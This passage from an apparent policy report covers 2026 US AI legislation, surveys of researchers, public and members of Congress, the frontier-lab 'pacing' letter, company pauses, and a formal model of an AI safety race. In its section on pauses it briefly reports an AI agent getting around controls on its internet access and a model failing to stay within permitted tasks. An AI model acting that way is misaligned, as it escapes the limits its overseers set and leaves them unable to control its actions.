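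The aides' answers are plausible, since they fit the bipartisan opposition to the moratorium, but they don't show which mix of federal and state rules the aides want. The option HillFaith describes as a "reasonable combination" of the two could mean the original FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite or Fiefia's division of labor.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers far more of Congress. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. Another, GPT-4o, then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things people can), how concerned they were about risks to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

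The author concluded that roughly 20 members, about 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously, and listed 21 by name: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders. By the author's descriptions, nine of the ten Democrats show at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans are mostly or entirely concerned about losing a race to China. The group is too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the list suggests that some members who expect very powerful AI see it mainly as a reason to go faster.

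This method can go wrong at each stage. The first model found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left these members out of the charts. Some may have strong private views or have said things in hearings that the web search missed. The search can also return old statements or inaccurate quotations, though the author checked many of the quotations and found very few errors.

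The scoring adds noise of its own. The author didn't simply take the score GPT-4o was most likely to give, but averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability. If the model put a 60% chance on a score of 90 and a 40% chance on 30, the member's score would be

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66

This makes the scores more stable from run to run, but a 66 can mean either that the member is moderately concerned or that the model alternated between two very different readings. It also doesn't correct a bias that affects every reading, such as a tendency to score dramatic language highly. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable. A firmer test would be to have people score a sample of members without seeing the model's scores, then compare the two sets.

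Even accurate scores would measure only what members say. A commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can voice concern about a problem but vote against every bill that addresses it. A member may also say little about AI in public but vote for strict rules.

The post predates the Hugging Face incident, and Congress has become more active since. In November more than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus led by two Democrats and a Republican. Two of its three leaders, Don Beyer of Virginia and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, were already among the post's 21. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Joining a caucus or co-sponsoring a bill is a better sign of commitment than a quotation, though joining a caucus takes little effort, and both groups are a small fraction of the 435 House members.

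### Why there is still no federal law

The public and much of Congress favor regulation in general, but Congress has to pass specific rules, and several groups in the American system can block them. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Senate at 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, two more Democrats than in early counts, so a bill that every Democrat supported would need four Republican votes.

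The president can also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 House members. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican House members. Trump has maintained that little regulation is needed. Two days after the election he posted that he was "100% in favor" of super intelligence, the term he prefers for AI, and that only "foolish leadership" would refuse the riches it brings.

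These hurdles don't stop every bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. It also changes federal permitting rules, which gives supporters of new construction a reason to vote for it. The FRONTIER Act was designed as a similar trade, with preemption for industry and safety rules for the public. By making the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed, Trahan may win over Democrats who rejected the trade but lose the Republicans whose votes she would need in the Senate.

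In September 2026, people familiar with Klobuchar's talks with Cruz and Thune described their bill as the only realistic chance of passing safety legislation before the midterms, then two months away. The senators had little time before Congress left to campaign, and no such law passed. Bills that haven't passed when a new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced.

Senate Democrats have also proposed different kinds of committee on AI. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to both candidates for majority leader on 19 November, asking for a plan on the first day and a special committee on AI. He was worried about entry-level jobs, energy bills, water, terrorism and AI that humans can't control. He wanted independent evaluation of AI companies and said Congress should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more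 capable successors. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the candidates, supported a joint committee and mandatory evaluation, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*.

According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", and neither Sanders nor Ron Wyden, who both expect to chair committees, endorsed the idea. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer had not said whether he supported a new committee.

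Schumer's record suggests that control of the Senate isn't enough to pass a major AI safety law. As majority leader in 2023, he held nine closed meetings on AI. They led to a report that recommended at least $32 billion in spending, but not to a major safety law. He blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, also blame the secrecy, because neither the press nor the public learned enough about the proposals to push for them. Both explanations could be right, though public hearings would not have changed the number of votes Schumer needed.

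The effect of lobbying on Congress is as hard to measure as the effect of the super PACs' attacks on Bores. The companies that fought for the moratorium lost by 98 votes, and CCIA failed to persuade Connecticut's Democratic governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026. By then OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national safety rules, so the industry's lobbyists weren't all seeking the same thing. Industry influence probably matters most in how a bill defines a developer, an audit or a stricter state law, which are details few voters follow.

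When Congress deadlocks, the states remain free to regulate. That favors supporters of strict rules over AI companies, especially now that Democrats hold 30 governorships, six more than before the election. Each new state law gives companies more reason to accept a demanding federal standard in exchange for preemption of state laws. Purser expects "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress partly for this reason. But Democrats also have a reason to hold out for a better deal, since they can keep passing state laws while they wait.

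## The AI industry: stated worry and company conduct

While Congress deadlocked, the companies that build frontier AI largely decided for themselves how fast to develop it. In 2026 many of their employees and some of their chief executives said AI could cause a catastrophe, and the companies kept building it. Researchers, employees and executives have different things to gain and lose from AI, so the views of one group don't reliably indicate the views of the others. A company's releases and spending are also better evidence of its priorities than its statements are.

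### Researchers

AI researchers are far more optimistic about AI than the public is, but they trust the companies that develop it only slightly more. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared two Pew surveys from 2024, one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and one of 5,410 adults from Pew's random panel:

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
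|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried that government regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | About 60% |
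| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The two groups differ by as much as 50 percentage points on the benefits of AI and by no more than 9 on who can be trusted with it. At least 29% of the experts must have both expected AI to have a good effect on jobs and worried about weak regulation, so optimism about AI doesn't imply opposition to regulation.

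*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of private-sector experts. The private-sector experts may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be reluctant to think badly of the people who pay them. Both groups had similar views of the government.

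Pew drew its experts from the programs of 21 AI conferences and did not weight their answers, because nobody knows the makeup of the profession. The published figures imply that about three-quarters of them were men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

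Pew asked about worries including false information, impersonation, bias and job loss, but not loss of control. AI Impacts asked about loss of control in a December 2024 survey of researchers, published in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% responded, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The 1,580 researchers exclude people AI Impacts invited by mistake.

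The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Kestin and Soares report that in the 2023 survey the average was 16.2% and the median 5%.

Researchers' concern probably rose a little between the two surveys, but less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to give round numbers when they estimate a probability, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. In 2023, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart.

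Wording had a large effect on another part of the survey. The researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. It's hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer than the first, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group asks similar questions in several ways because it has found that answers depend on the framing. The extinction estimates deserve the same caution. They show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't establish whether the true risk is 5% or 20%.

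The low response rate is also a concern, particularly since it was down from 15% in 2023, when AI Impacts received 2,778 responses. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share with that view would be about 34%, instead of 51%. A difference that large seems unlikely, because the survey's stated subject was progress in AI, not its dangers. Even then, about a third of the field would see a substantial risk of a permanent catastrophe.

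Researchers worry more about misuse than about loss of control. In the same survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, around 70% for dangerous groups gaining access to tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also divided on a slowdown. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. A larger share (72%) wanted more research on AI safety, which would not require a slowdown.

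All of this came before the incidents of 2026. In a later survey by the news site Cybernews, conducted from 1 to 9 October 2026, nearly 40% of researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Cybernews had only 103 respondents, so the margin of error would be about 9 points even if the sample were random. There is no clear sign that the break-in at Hugging Face persuaded researchers to favor a slowdown.

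Experts who specialize in AI risk are more alarmed. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 of them over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, and single hurricanes have cost more than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 269 of the 272 panelists had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who think a danger is serious are more likely to work on it.

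Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Like members of the public, researchers can think the risk is real and still worry more about something else.

### Employees

These surveys cover few of the people who build frontier AI. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey used to find researchers. Only nine members of the MIT panel said they worked for a frontier AI company. Most evidence about these employees comes from what they choose to say in public.

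The largest such statement is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

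The request is for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A signatory need not think that development should slow now. The headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* overstates the request, though the article describes it accurately. The signatories may differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is and when a slowdown would be justified.

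The letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August, and the total later reached 1,386. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within about a day, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

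More than 80% of the eventual signatories had signed by launch day, so the organizers must have collected most of the names privately. Outsiders don't know whom they asked or how many refused. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) describes the signatories as verified, which rules out fake names but doesn't make the signatories representative of AI workers.

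It's also unclear what total the signatories should be compared with. To use two invented totals, 1,386 signatories would be 14% of the people working on frontier models at these companies if there were 10,000 of them, but under 5% if there were 30,000. Counting every employee would make even less sense, because most people at Google and Microsoft have little to do with frontier AI. Not signing doesn't show indifference either, since some employees may have wanted a stronger letter, feared for their careers or never heard of it. Signing was probably easier for people whose own bosses had signed. An anonymous survey of everyone who works on frontier models would be much better evidence, but no company has published one.

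The letter does show that well over a thousand people in the industry, some very senior, were willing to associate themselves publicly with preparing for a slowdown. That would have been harder a few years earlier. In an earlier open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

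Some employees have gone much further than the letter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. This is a much stronger claim than a 10% answer in the AI Impacts survey, whose main question set no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and he added that the risk from current models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He also said that researchers did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

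Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic helped prompt the Senate talks on a safety bill. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) treats the two statements as one warning, but Coxon's claim is about what his colleagues believe, and he can't show how many of them share the belief he heard from some. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

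### Executives

Amodei has been the most outspoken of the chief executives. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay warning of "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage without quick and sensible intervention, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but it could hardly have done the same with the other two proposals, which depend on other companies and governments.

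Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Over the summer, he had already called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had then said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

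Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that AI companies didn't need to slow down together. He noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. All three executives therefore accept that a company should sometimes hold a model back, but they disagree about whether each company can be left to decide this alone. The answer depends largely on how much a company loses by waiting when its rivals don't.

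Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the French magazine Alliancy in September that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he's right, today's systems won't develop into machines that outthink people, and estimates like Hubinger's are about something that nobody yet knows how to build. His argument is much less reassuring about other harms, because a system can break into a company's servers or help someone commit fraud without being as intelligent as a person in every respect.

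### Pauses, releases and spending

The companies sometimes paused work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after an AI agent got around controls on its internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests, Reuters reported.

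These decisions were real sacrifices, especially shelving the release. But each pause was temporary and followed evidence of a specific problem. Both companies could also keep selling their existing models while training stopped.

In February, before any of these incidents, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. That pledge had applied regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

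OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The public call for a slower pace had no visible effect on either company's products that month. This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because slowing frontier development doesn't mean stopping all releases, and a company may have tested a new model thoroughly.

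Spending is the clearest sign of what companies expect to do next. After the first quarter, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for AI, but much of it pays for data centers, some of which OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, Reuters reported, citing one source. At that rate, falling a year behind rivals could put tens of billions of dollars in sales at risk. Companies could easily fit a two-week pause into such plans, but a long slowdown would leave them with large investments that earned less than expected.

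### A model of the race

Companies can race even when all of them fear the result. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed how with a simple mathematical model. It assumes that several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

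c − s

wins, so a less capable team can overtake a better one by skimping on precautions. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

In the model, success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Every team wants to avoid a disaster, because no outcome is worse for it.

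Suppose, for illustration, that two companies know each other's capabilities, with company A at 0.8, company B at 0.6, and enmity at 0.5. If both took full precautions, A would win safely. But B could overtake A by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. B would then have about a 79% chance of a success worth 1, instead of the 0.5 it gets when A succeeds.

A can prevent this by trimming its own safety slightly, but B can then undercut it again. This continues until undercutting no longer pays. If A's safety is s and its lead is Δ, B must lower its safety to just below s − Δ to win. If B stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). B therefore undercuts whenever

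s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The most safety A can afford is its lead divided by the enmity, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A still wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster:

| Situation | Winner | Chance of disaster | Expected value for A | Expected value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full precautions | A | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A takes full precautions, B undercuts | B | About 20% | About 0.4 | About 0.8 |
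| Neither can gain by changing its safety | A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both companies end up worse off than if both had been careful, but neither can fix this alone, because if A raised its safety, B would overtake it. An agreement would help both, provided each could check that the other was keeping it. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools to make such checks possible.

Anthropic's change of policy in February fits the model closely. In the model, a company with a large lead can take full precautions, but one with a rival close behind can't. In the example, a lead of 0.5 or more would be enough. More competitors also make the model's race more dangerous, because the two leading teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster in the model is 42% with two companies and 67% with five.

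A less obvious result is that the danger grows when companies know how capable they and their rivals are. With the same numbers, two companies that don't know even their own capabilities would both take full precautions. This matters for proposals such as embedded evaluators, because evidence that a rival is taking precautions makes it easier to trust an agreement, but evidence that the rival is only slightly behind could make the race worse.

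Armstrong and colleagues published their model in 2013, before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, and it leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all sold similar products for years. In the model, cutting safety always helps a team win, but a real company with an unreliable product can lose customers or end up in court, and some precautions make a product better. These differences suggest that the real risk is lower than in the example, though nobody can measure a company's s or e. The model is useful for showing that dangerous behavior doesn't require reckless people.

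There is some evidence that companies face this kind of pressure. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The MIT panel rated competitive dynamics among the most severe of its 24 risks. When Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US military, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take it up, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Employees of OpenAI and Google objected that officials were trying to divide the two companies "with fear that the other will give in".

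### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Quartz noted that Amodei's January essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Safety rules can also protect established companies, because costs such as audits weigh more on a start-up than on a company with billions in revenue.

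Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives critics some support. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed a statement defending such models. Amodei warned that they could help criminals and authoritarian governments, and he called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Such a crackdown would make Anthropic's products harder to copy. But Amodei also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. And a company that sincerely feared misuse would have reason to worry about models it can't switch off or withdraw.

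People outside the AI companies are also worried, which the marketing explanation doesn't account for. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016, before OpenAI or Anthropic sold a chatbot, and most of its respondents probably work elsewhere. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", the International Business Times reports, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Among the experts Pew surveyed, those at universities distrusted AI companies more than those in industry did. One would expect the opposite if the companies were the main source of the concern.

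Coxon denied that his colleagues' fears were "a marketing stunt" and said that executives softened their private views when speaking to the press. If that's true, the companies have been playing down the danger. His claim is hard to check, but he made it while accusing both his former employers of irresponsibility, which few companies would want as publicity. Employees have also protested against confidentiality agreements, which they would hardly have needed to do if their employers had wanted them to talk about the risks.

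The charge that companies want to shut out rivals is harder to dismiss, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also help a large company. It is better to judge a proposal by its details than by its supporters' motives. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train very large models, so most start-ups would not bear its costs. A rule that required a license even for developers of small models would deserve more suspicion.

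The companies are also divided internally. OpenAI endorsed the letter on pacing in July, the same year its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a super PAC that favors light regulation. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI's stated concern was insincere, because Brockman spent his own money and the company later called for mandatory national rules. But a legislator who took OpenAI's position seriously could still have faced attack ads paid for by one of its leaders.

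## Surveys that put the same questions to many countries

Americans were among the most worried about AI in a survey of 25 countries that Pew Research Center ran in the first half of 2025. Pew asked adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, the same share as in Italy and well above the 25-country median of 34% (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The median counts each country equally, whatever its population.

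The comparison with China matters most for the argument about an AI race, but it is the hardest to make because China isn't among Pew's 25 countries. It also isn't among the 15 countries where Public First polled more than 18,000 people, according to GZERO Media (2026). Public First is a British research firm with no link to the American political group Public First Action.

### Which surveys include China

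Almost all the evidence comparing Chinese opinion with opinion elsewhere comes from online surveys. The polling company Ipsos runs one called the AI Monitor every year. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes Chinese results for 2025 that Ipsos supplied but may not have published itself. It also summarizes a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG.

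Three other online surveys cover both China and the United States. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports what Generation Z, the youngest adults, think of the dangers of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment on regulation in seven countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked about military AI in nine countries.

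| Survey | Interviews | Countries | People | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | January–June 2025, mostly by phone or in person | 25 | 28,333 outside the US, plus two US samples | No |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2025, online | 30 | 23,216 | Only in the extra data |
| Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025, online | 47 | 48,340 | Yes |
| GlobeScan | July–August 2025, online | 33 markets | 31,960 | Yes |
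| Lundgren and Tallberg | December 2025, online | 7 | 14,239 | Yes |
| Jungherr and colleagues | January 2026, online | 9 | 9,000 | Yes |
| Public First | Reported June 2026 | 15 | Over 18,000 | No |

### How the countries compare

| Item | US | China | Germany | France | Britain | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew, 2025) | 50% | – | 29% | 35% | 39% | 28% | 19% |
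| More excited than concerned (Pew, 2025) | 10% | – | 17% | 15% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI (Pew, 2025) | 47% | – | 51% | 52% | 41% | 53% | 14% |
| Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos, 2025) | 31% | – | 49% | 42% | 39% | 32% | 65% |
| Generation Z: dangers of AI are "very serious" (GlobeScan, 2025) | 40% | 13% | 24% | 18% | 30% | 12% | 40% |
| AI requires regulation, average from 1 to 7 (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025) | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.3 | – | 5.5 | – | 4.8 |

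The most consistent finding is that Americans are among the most worried about AI. The United States ranks first or joint first for worry in the Pew and GlobeScan surveys. In the Public First poll, the United States and Canada had the largest margins of people who thought AI would make society worse over those who thought it would make society better. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that in the 2026 AI Monitor, Americans were the most likely of 32 nationalities to expect AI to damage their country's economy.

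Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI wherever they appear in these surveys. In the 2025 Ipsos data, they and Indonesians were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of either group were nervous. Stanford HAI also reports that 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% across all countries.

Europeans fall between Americans and Chinese, but their views vary widely. Germans are less concerned than the median country in Pew's study, while Britons resemble Americans. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous and 29% said the products excited them, compared with averages of 50% and 51% across the 32 countries. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. But according to Stanford HAI, that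 share rose by five points between 2022 and 2025, so the apparent trend depends on the years compared.

A country's rank can also change greatly from one survey to another, so a single ranking is weak evidence about its attitudes. Italians were joint first for concern in the Pew study, yet only 13% of young Italians told GlobeScan that the dangers of AI were very serious, the same share as in China. Indians were second from last in the Pew study and joint first in GlobeScan's. Age explains some of this, since Pew found older adults more concerned than younger ones in 18 of its 25 countries. Pew interviewed Indians in person, and about a quarter of them didn't answer the question about concern and excitement. GlobeScan reached only Indians who answer online surveys, and they probably know more about AI than those Pew interviewed.

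Whether Europeans appear to favor innovation also depends on the alternative they are offered. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 63% of Germans and 65% of French people thought it more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI than to protect affected industries through regulation, compared with 53% of Americans. Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation. Protecting an industry from competition and protecting people from harm are different aims, so the same person can favor innovation in the Ipsos question and safety in the experiment.

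### Trust in regulators

In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries with results for this question, which did not include China. The average was 54%, and the highest share was 81%, in Singapore. Pew found more trust among Americans in March 2025, when 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Pew counted people with "some" trust as well as "a lot", which may have raised the figure. It found lower trust in Greece (22%), which Ipsos did not survey.

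In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country, and only 13% trusted China.

The medians mostly measure each power's general reputation, since few respondents can have compared American, EU and Chinese AI rules. In Turkey, 57% of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those who disliked it. In Poland, the equivalent figures for the EU were 61% and 17%. China's median of 27% is therefore poor evidence of what foreigners think of Chinese AI policy. The medians also predate all the AI incidents of 2026.

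### Questions about danger and control

Most of these questions are about products, jobs or trust. Someone can be nervous about a product that uses AI because it might mishandle personal data, without having thought about AI systems that people can't stop.

GlobeScan came closer by asking people to rate "the dangers of artificial intelligence" as a global problem, from very serious to not at all serious. The 27-point gap between young Americans and young Chinese is too large to be due to chance. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per market, and if a fifth belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points. But respondents decided for themselves which dangers to think of. GlobeScan's commentary is mostly about jobs and economic opportunity, and a young American who fears never finding an office job could well have answered "very serious".

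Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents whether more decision-making by AI risked a loss of control over people's lives, and whether unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence. They combined these answers with others about unemployment and the manipulation of voters into a single score for perceived risk, which they used to explain attitudes to military AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity because they think AI is dangerous.

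Respondents also judged six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defense system had the least support in each of the nine countries, including China, the United States, Germany, France and Britain. This is good evidence that Chinese, American and European respondents are all reluctant to let machines kill without a person's approval, though an autonomous weapon that works as its owners intend isn't a case of loss of control.

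In the Public First poll, loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". Slightly more than one in three people named the development of AI as one of their main worries for the coming five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Only 6% of American voters named AI as one of their top two issues that June. The gap is probably because respondents in the Public First poll could choose several concerns and were thinking ahead. GZERO Media gives no country figures for the fear of losing control, so readers can't tell from its report whether Americans feel it more than Germans or Indians do.

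### An experiment on safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment is the best available comparison of priorities in China and the West, because it made people choose. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The aim was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
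- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would be either national or international.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation.

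That figure understates the preference slightly. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the choice revealed nothing about safety. If p is the share who chose safety in the other 57%, then

0.57 × (p − (1 − p)) = 0.12

which gives p ≈ 0.61. When people had to decide between the two aims, about 6 in 10 chose safety and 4 in 10 chose innovation. This is a clear majority, but smaller than the 73% of Americans who chose safe and responsible development in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The experiment asked people to weigh several features at once, which makes it harder to give the answer that sounds most respectable.

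The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India and weakest in China. The Chinese estimate leaned toward safety but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, meaning that a result at least this far from zero would occur about 7% of the time if Chinese respondents had no preference). It was significant without survey weights. Chinese respondents probably lean toward safety, but much less than Americans do.

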